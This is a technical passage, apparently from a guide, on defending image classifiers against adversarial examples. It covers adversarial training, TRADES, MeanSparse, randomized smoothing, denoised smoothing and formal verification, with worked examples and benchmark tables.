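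However, a black-box attack using samples prepared on a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 70.6%, six points lower than the white-box attack had. Habibi and colleagues report this and concede that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. Based on their own results, the defence's robust accuracy is at most about 71%. A re-test would start with more random draws, since Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 per step against "Ensemble everything everywhere".

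## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model as it trains and teaches it to classify the resulting adversarial samples correctly. The method remained effective in the ICLR 2018 re-test, and the highest-ranked models on RobustBench still rely on it. It has raised robust accuracy considerably since 2017, but it increases computing time and usually lowers clean accuracy.

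### Training on the attacker's samples

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula, a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the perturbation budget allows, and E is the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss for a picture is low enough, no permitted change can alter the label the model gives it. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with PGD and the guarantee no longer holds.

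For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each to a random point within the budget of eight pixel levels.
2. With the weights fixed, take seven PGD steps of two levels each.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels.
4. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little to lower it.

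The network changes slightly after each batch, so the program has to make new adversarial samples for the next one. One random start per picture is enough, because training uses each picture many times and draws a new start each time.

Step 4 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial samples fall steadily during training.

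The three-feature classifier from the first section had weights (0.5, −0.4, 0.6), and the attacked input (0.4, 0.7, 0.0) flipped its label with a score of −0.08. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 0.5, a single adversarial training update adds 0.26 times the attacked input to the weights. The new weights are (0.604, −0.218, 0.6), and the attacked input now scores 0.604 × 0.4 − 0.218 × 0.7, or 0.09, so the label no longer flips. The sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far the attacker can move the score, fell from 1.5 to 1.42. An update on the unaltered input would have raised it to 1.57.

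A tester has to attack the network again after adversarial training. HEART's tutorial *How to Create Defenses* shows why with a toy example of 12 aerial images. Before the training, the model classified 4 of the 12 correctly under attack. Afterwards, it classified 7 of the same saved adversarial samples correctly, but only 4 of the samples from a fresh attack on the new weights.

### What the attack steps cost

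Each PGD step needs one gradient calculation and the weight update needs another, so training with a k-step attack takes k + 1 gradient calculations per batch, or eight for a seven-step attack, compared with one in ordinary training.

Computing time grows a little less steeply, because computing the gradient with respect to a picture takes less work than computing it with respect to all the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the work in forward passes, which are single runs of the network from picture to scores. Ordinary training takes about three passes per picture, one for the scores and the equivalent of two for the gradient. An attack step takes about two. Their recipe, with ten steps and a more elaborate loss, took 27 passes, nine times as many as ordinary training. By the same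 count, seven steps with the plain loss take 17 passes, almost six times as many.

Training with FGSM instead of PGD saves time and is reasonable at small budgets, where the loss is close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same samples as PGD. At large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that the network learned to recognise the narrow range of samples that FGSM produces. It did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to PGD.

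### TRADES

In plain adversarial training the network sees only altered pictures. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has separate terms for clean accuracy and for stability under attack:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for the picture x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The attack now searches for the change that moves the probabilities furthest from their clean values, without using the true label. The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy.

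To see the weight at work, suppose that two networks give these probabilities for a picture whose true class comes first.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, unaltered picture | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Probabilities, attacked picture | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Divergence | 0.097 | 0.006 |
| Total with β = 1 | 0.454 | 0.517 |
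| Total with β = 5 | 0.841 | 0.541 |

Network A gives the right answer a higher probability on the clean picture, and network B's output changes less under attack. Training favours A when β = 1 and B when β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used. A developer who needs more clean accuracy can therefore lower β, but each setting requires a full training run.

TRADES does not always outperform plain adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small network reached 84.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under attack with plain adversarial training, compared with 83.0% and 47.0% with TRADES. The paper gives β for TRADES as 0.6, which may be a misprint for 6, because such a low value should have favoured clean accuracy.

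### Overfitting and synthetic images

Networks memorise adversarial samples more readily than they learn to resist new ones. Amini and colleagues report that one leading CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.2% of clean training images and 93.3% of clean test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.4% on the training images and 73.9% on the test images, a gap of nearly 20 points.

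In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on the attacked training images keeps rising. The figures above come from a finished network, so they show the gap between training and test accuracy but not the decline. A simple remedy is to check robust accuracy after every pass through the data and keep the best version of the network. Amini and colleagues did this for their small networks, but they used the test images to choose the best version, which slightly inflates the result. A developer should set aside separate images for this choice.

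More training data can reduce memorisation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers train a generative model to produce more. Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million different synthetic images. In the runs behind their scaling laws, the network saw nearly every image only once, so it had little chance to memorise any of them.

The quality of the generated pictures matters as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The seven generators in the study had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. With poor pictures, the network overfitted sooner and adding more of them helped little. A network trained only on good generated pictures reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, beating the previous record by Wang and colleagues, who had mixed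 real and generated pictures.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The table traces the record for L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | not given | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
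| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The first robust accuracy figure, for the 2017 network, was measured with 20-step PGD, and the rest with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger, so the 2017 network would probably score somewhat lower against it. The figure for Gowal and colleagues comes from CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a secondary ranking that omits the last two records.

Most of the recent gain came from larger networks and many more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that earlier teams had divided their computing poorly between the two. With the same amount of training computing that Wang and colleagues used for a network of 267 million weights, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.6%, about a point higher. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computing to process each image in use, which a developer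 may value more than the extra point. A network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more computing to train to the same loss.

### A ceiling near 90%

To find out how far scale alone could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

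where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last one doesn't. The team also fitted a straight line that converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which runs about a point above AutoAttack.

A network with 316 million weights, trained on 100 million perfect images, would have a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of about 74%. Accuracy would rise to about 79% with 1 billion images and about 81% with 10 billion. With unlimited weights and images, the loss would still be 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of just under 90%.

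The ceiling depends on the assumptions. A second formula, which treats overfitting in more detail, gives a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% robust accuracy. With images as good as those from one of the best current generators, the first formula gives only about 84%. All of these figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest training run, based on one type of network and one data set. The broad conclusion that scale alone will not bring robust accuracy close to 100% does not depend on the exact figure. Even reaching about 90%, the level the team estimated for people, would take some 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

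People do not reach 100% accuracy either, because some attacked images no longer show the labelled object. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had turned into errors for their best network. On average, they classified about 64% of these correctly, 25 percentage points fewer than for the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. The team classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

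The result suggests that a change of eight levels can alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, although there were only three viewers, all from the team that built the network, and the images have only 32 by 32 pixels. A contract requirement of 95% robust accuracy at this budget would be higher than the accuracy the viewers achieved, and a tester should look at the failed images before counting them all against the model.

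### MeanSparse and the ImageNet record

Amini and colleagues set the current record by modifying the network from Bartoldson and colleagues instead of training a new one. They inserted a small operation before each activation function, the non-linear step in a layer. They first run the training images through the network and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel, the set of values that one filter produces. The operation then replaces any value within α standard deviations of its channel's mean with that mean and leaves all other values unchanged. If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and α is 0.25, everything between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.40. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

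The preparation took under two minutes for two CIFAR-10 networks and about an hour and a half for each of two ImageNet networks. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. However, the method depends on the network already being adversarially trained. On an ordinarily trained network, accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 stayed at practically zero.

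The gain is suspect because inside the band the output is constant and the gradient is zero. Thermometer encoding had the same flaw, and BPDA broke it. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients and offer two checks, both on a small network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. Under an adaptive attack designed to avoid changes that MeanSparse would erase, accuracy was 53.6% with MeanSparse and 51.6% without it. These results suggest that part of the gain is real. But they do not describe an attack that replaces the operation on the backward pass, and they did not run their adaptive attack on the record network, so the underlying network's 73.7% is the better-supported figure.

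MeanSparse also holds the ImageNet record, at the smaller budget of 4/255. Adding it to an adversarially trained Swin-L, a transformer network for images, raised robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%, with clean accuracy at about 78.9%.

No later leaderboard entry has beaten these scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reported that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Habibi and colleagues reported 76.6%, which would be a new CIFAR-10 record, but that figure did not hold under their own transferred attack.

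### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what an undefended model would achieve. Bunzel set out to provide this baseline, and the resulting loss in clean accuracy, for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

The answer depends on the undefended model chosen for comparison, so Bunzel used several. Some come from the rankings on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, including the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten. Another is the best model available by the year the defended model appeared. The last is an undefended network of the same architecture, or a related one where nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture. The table gives the mean drops in accuracy in percentage points.

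| Data set and budget | Defended models | Cost against the best model | Cost against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The accuracy lost to adversarial training is smaller when the defended and undefended models share an architecture, because the best undefended models have other advantages. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model scores 99.5%, while an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a network that many robustness researchers use, scores 96.0%. Adversarial training doesn't explain that 3.5-point difference, since neither model uses it. Comparing models from the same year makes almost no difference, because the leading undefended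 models appeared early and remained the most accurate.

One entry in the table is doubtful. Bunzel gives the top CIFAR-100 model a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below the matched network, which implies that the undefended network scores 95.34%. That is the substitute architecture's score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75%. If the other substitutes have the same error, the 17.5-point figure is too high, and the 14.0-point figure from ten exact matches is the safer estimate.

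The means also include many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at L∞ 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best undefended model. That gap is less than half the average gap for the whole group. A developer should treat the table as a rough guide to the likely drop in clean accuracy and measure the actual drop by training the same network on the same data with and without attacks.

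### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss of accuracy on clean images is inherent. Their proof concerns an artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might be +1 or −1 and agree with the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

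An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' average from +0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error rate d has robust accuracy of at most d × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

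The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real images only if they contain features that are useful on average and that an attack can reverse within the budget. If any two pictures of different classes lie more than twice the budget apart, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists in principle, even if current training doesn't find it. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that part of the conflict comes from the definition of robust error, under which a model must give the same answer throughout the budget even where the right answer changes. This happens with the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, where a viewer sees a different object after the attack but the test still counts only the old label as correct.

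For a given network and data set, adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, but better data and larger networks evidently improve both clean and robust accuracy. Bunzel could match 184 defended models to an undefended architecture and found only two with higher clean accuracy than their match, by 0.4 points each. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the same network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Compared with that adversarially trained network, the one from Bartoldson and colleagues has clean accuracy more than 6 points higher and robust accuracy nearly 28 points higher. The undefended networks in these comparisons were seldom trained on the same synthetic images, so the remaining loss of clean accuracy may be somewhat larger than it looks.

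### When the attacker ignores the budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular kind of input change. Amini and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, against L∞ changes of up to 8/255, and attacked it with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| L∞, 2/255 | 77.7% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 68.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 (as in training) | 49.1% |
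| L∞, 12/255 | 28.1% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 12.0% |
| L2, 0.5 | 60.0% |

Accuracy falls gradually as perturbations exceed the training limit of 8/255, dropping several percentage points at each further level. At 16/255, it is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The last row shows the effect of a different norm. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly across the image, is about as large as an L∞ change of two levels, which leaves 77.7% accuracy. The L2 attack leaves only 60.0%, because the attacker can concentrate the change where it does the most damage. The 20 models in RobustBench's ranking for L2 changes of 0.5 average 76.4% against that attack. Many of them are larger, so the different norm explains only part of the 16-point difference.

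The loss is greater when the attacker can choose among many kinds of change. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models with several norms and spatial changes such as shifts and rotations, and reports a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case accuracy. In a larger comparison that Talluri cites, Dai and colleagues attacked 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When they counted only the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Some of the 180 combinations may have been stronger than a real attacker could use unnoticed, but good average accuracy clearly does not protect a model when the attacker can choose the most effective attack.

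Training against several attack types at once helps but takes more computation. Dai and colleagues have also proposed adding new attacks to the training as they appear. This improves resistance to the attacks used in training but does not guarantee resistance to others.

### What the developer needs

Adversarial training requires changing the model's weights, so a company that can use a bought model only through a supplier's interface cannot adopt it. MeanSparse needs no retraining, but it requires an adversarially trained network and access to that network's internals and training images.

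The second prerequisite is labelled data, because the weight update uses the true label, and so does the attack in plain adversarial training. A developer with few labelled images can try synthetic ones, if a generator can produce good enough images. The evidence that this works comes mainly from CIFAR-10, where the generators are unusually good. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 defended models used no extra data.

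Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. The network must correctly classify a whole region around each picture as well as the picture itself, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider so that it could learn such a boundary. A product that has to run on a small chip may not have room for a network that large.

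Training the ResNet-18 in the last table took about six hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed in their 3,000-year estimate, that would take at least four weeks on a single top-end processor. The developer should multiply the time for one run by the number of runs needed to choose β and the other settings.

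The developer must fix the perturbation budget before training, because it is part of the training objective. If the threat model later changes from 4/255 to 8/255, or from small changes across the whole image to a sticker in one corner, the developer has to retrain the network and repeat the tests.

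## Defences with a guarantee: randomized smoothing and patch masking

A certified defence includes a procedure that proves, for a given picture, that no change within the budget alters the answer. Its certified accuracy therefore does not depend on which attacks a tester tried, unlike the scores of adversarially trained networks. Certified defences usually require much more computing per answer and cover only changes that are very small or confined to one part of the picture.

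### A majority vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a certified defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change it withstands. Their certification program takes four steps:

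1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their tests, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh and much larger batch, 100,000 in their tests, and count the copies that get the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives a noisy copy that label.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label with the L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

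Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 80,400 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The true share is at least 0.80 with 99.9% confidence, so R = 0.5 × 0.84, or about 0.42. If 99,100 copies get the label, p is 0.99 and R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The radius also depends on the number of copies. If 804 of 1,000 copies get the label, the share is still 80.4%, but the lower bound falls to about 0.76 and the radius to about 0.36.

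When an attacker changes the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ, but the old and new clouds still mostly overlap if δ is small compared with the noise. The proof relies on this overlap. The tester knows only that f gives the label to a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers with that share, the one that loses the label on the most copies when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length d, this worst classifier still gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies. In the first example, the share would fall from 80% to 60% after a move of 0.3 and reach 50% at 0.42. Since f can do no worse, the label keeps its majority for moves up to R.

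The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size or design. The radius is the largest that can be proved from p alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p would change its answer.

The simple formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. *Position* (2025), a paper whose full title says that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the more general form, which also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's share:

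R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.80 and q = 0.05, the radius is 0.62, compared with 0.42 from the simple formula. The simple formula therefore understates the radius for a picture whose votes for other classes are spread over many of them.

### Abstentions and wrong certificates

The certificate is statistical and can be wrong. By chance, the noisy copies may agree more often than f would in the long run. If the true share then lies below the calculated bound, the radius may be too large. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of this at 0.1% per picture in most of their tests, so a tester who certifies 1,000 pictures should expect at most one faulty certificate on average.

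The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5, no picture can have a certified radius above 1.9, however robust the classifier is.

A product in use often needs only a label, which takes far fewer copies. On ImageNet, the classifier from Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per picture with 100 copies. It returns a label only if the label leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and otherwise abstains. It abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000.

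An attacker can make abstentions much more common. In the first example, a change of length 0.40 lies inside the certified radius of 0.42, but it could cut the label's share of the votes from 80% to 52%. The correct label keeps its majority, as the theorem guarantees, but a program that counts 517 votes for it out of 1,000 cannot distinguish this from a tie, so it abstains. Smoothing thus guarantees, apart from the small statistical risk, that the attack does not replace the certified answer with a wrong one, but the product may give no answer. A written requirement has to state whether an abstention counts as an error and what the product does after one.

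### Training for noise, or removing it

The theorem holds for every classifier, but a useful radius requires one that can classify noisy pictures accurately. At σ = 0.5, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of half the full pixel range, and ordinary networks are not trained on pictures this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pictures with the same amount of noise as in certification. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, found that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training. This makes the method much less appealing to a company that has bought a finished model, even though in theory it works with any classifier.

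Denoised smoothing avoids the retraining by cleaning each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, as the denoiser. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. Other defences also clean inputs with a diffusion model but take no vote, so they have no guarantee.

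The diffusion model takes input in the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, so the program sets α so that (1 − α)/α equals σ². For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, α is 0.8, and the program multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8, or 0.894, before denoising it. This scale runs from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halved the radii to express them on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Running the denoiser only once per copy gave blurry pictures but more accurate labels than running the full generating process, which adds new noise at every step and fills in sharp detail that may belong to a different class. A more advanced sampler without this added noise did better still. At the highest noise level, it raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the denoiser per copy.

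### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of all test pictures that get the right label and a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Suppose three of five pictures get the right label, with radii of 1.16, 0.60 and 0.42, one gets a wrong label with a radius of 0.90, and the program abstains on the last. Certified accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1. The picture with the wrong label also has a valid certificate, because a certificate proves only that the answer is stable.

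The table gives the best certified accuracy for each L2 budget, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets.

| L2 budget | Noise σ | Noise-trained network (2019) | Denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
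| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy for the budget of 2.0. This must be an error, since even a unanimous vote certifies at most 1.9 at that noise level, and Carlini and colleagues list 44% clean accuracy for the same result.

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. With σ = 0.25, the denoised classifier certifies 71.1% of pictures at a budget of 0.5 and none at 1.0, because of the cap on the radius. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. The undefended classifier used in the last column scores 88.6% on clean pictures, and the defence lowers this by 5.8 points at σ = 0.25 and 28.6 points at σ = 1. A developer must therefore choose the budget before the noise level, as in adversarial training, although changing it later does not require a new denoiser.

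The newer figures come from 1,000 images, giving a margin of error of about 3 points, and the older ones from 500, giving about 4 points. The 22-point improvement at the smallest budget is well outside these margins. At a budget of 3.0, the denoiser brings little benefit, and an earlier method reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise the diffusion model generates features of the wrong class.

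Part of the improvement may come from data, since the ordinary classifier was trained on a dataset larger than ImageNet. The team checked this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. A classifier with extra training data certified 63.0% of pictures, and one trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 55.7%. After brief fine-tuning on denoised pictures, the second reached 63.8%, so a developer who can do a little training does not need the extra data. The models in RobustBench's ranking for the same budget average 76.4% under attack. They are different models, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much lower measured accuracy is with a guarantee.

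Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier together process 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for one copy. Developers should measure the time on their own hardware before promising certificates for live inputs.

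### Faster certificates since 2025

Later work has mainly reduced the computation this takes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to label noisy pictures directly, so each copy needs one pass and no separate denoiser. On ImageNet, it reports certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. However, it again requires training a network to classify noisy pictures, which denoised smoothing had made unnecessary.

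*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the trade-off between small and large radii. A picture near the boundary of its class needs little noise, while one far from it can tolerate more. But if σ varied freely with the picture, the attacker's change would also change σ, and the comparison of two equal clouds would no longer hold. The paper proves that σ may vary between pictures as long as it is constant within each certified region. It reports strong results at both small and large radii with a modest increase in computing.

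Lin and colleagues go further and replace the noisy copies with a formula. They approximate the network near the picture by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and draw samples from the resulting distribution instead of running the network again. They report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. They also claim that the guarantee holds even if the network was not trained with noise. However, the confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution. Drawing more samples narrows the uncertainty about that distribution but does not measure how much it differs from the real network's. Before accepting such a certificate in place of an ordinary one, a tester should compare the two on a few hundred pictures.

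### A third of a pixel level

An L2 radius of 0.5 is very small for a large picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by t produces a change of L2 length √150,528 × t, or about 388t. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255. This is a third of one pixel level, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. An attacker who alters every value by one level produces a change of length 1.52, about three times the radius.

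The usual ImageNet budget for adversarial training is 4/255, which is twelve times larger per value. Smoothing would need a radius of 6.1 to cover it, but even at σ = 1 it certifies only 3.8 when all 100,000 copies get the same vote. The 71.1% certified accuracy at L2 0.5 is therefore no evidence that the smoothed classifier would exceed the record network's 62.1% accuracy against L∞ changes of 4/255.

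The guarantee covers concentrated changes better. The same radius allows a change of eight levels to 254 values, which is 0.17% of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues defend using randomized smoothing on large pictures on the grounds that these remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each block of four by four pixels turns a 224-pixel picture into a 56-pixel one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger picture can take four times the σ and have four times the guaranteed radius. But the larger picture has 16 times as many values, so the guaranteed change per value stays about the same.

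### Proofs without sampling

Deterministic verification uses the network's weights to prove that a label holds. It doesn't rely on random samples, so the proof has no sampling error. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with formal methods of this kind.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, replaces each input value with the range the attacker can reach and calculates the resulting range of each later value. The three-feature classifier from the first section had the weights (0.5, −0.4, 0.6) and gave the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.22. If each feature may move by up to 0.1, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, and the score lies between 0.07 and 0.37. Because the score is always positive, this proves that no attack within these ranges can change the answer from "yes". If each feature may move by up to 0.2, the score can fall to −0.08, so the proof correctly fails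 because an attack exists.

Interval bounds become too wide in a deep network because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose two units in a layer both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1. If a method of this type fails to prove that a label is safe, the label may still be safe.

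Branch and bound removes this doubt by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. If a unit's input could be negative or positive, the verifier considers the two cases separately. Within each case the unit is linear, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting cases until it has proved the label in all of them, found an adversarial sample, or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases.

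According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods in 2019 worked only on networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only after training that limited what the networks could learn. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives results on harder problems, including networks for TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. Of 200 TinyImageNet cases, the verifier α-β-CROWN proved 137, found counterexamples in 38 and left 25 undecided.

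A proof also depends on the verifier being free of errors. On a language benchmark with 1,080 cases, the judges penalised one tool for 403 wrong results and another for one wrong result. α-β-CROWN solved all 1,080 without a penalty. A contract that accepts proofs should name the verifier and its version, and a second tool can recheck a sample of the results.

Developers usually get provably robust networks by training them for that purpose. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares several such networks on CIFAR-10. IBP trains on interval bounds, and STAPS refines it. The paper's own network, BRONet, belongs to a different family.

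| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | L∞ 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | L∞ 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| BRONet | L2 36/255 | 81.6% | not comparable | 70.6% |
| BRONet | L2 108/255 | 81.6% | not comparable | 42.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight levels, IBP's accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy are only 0.1 points apart, so its worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly, but it is low. Adversarial training at the same budget has reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean images. At this budget, developers currently have to choose between a high measured accuracy and a modest proven one.

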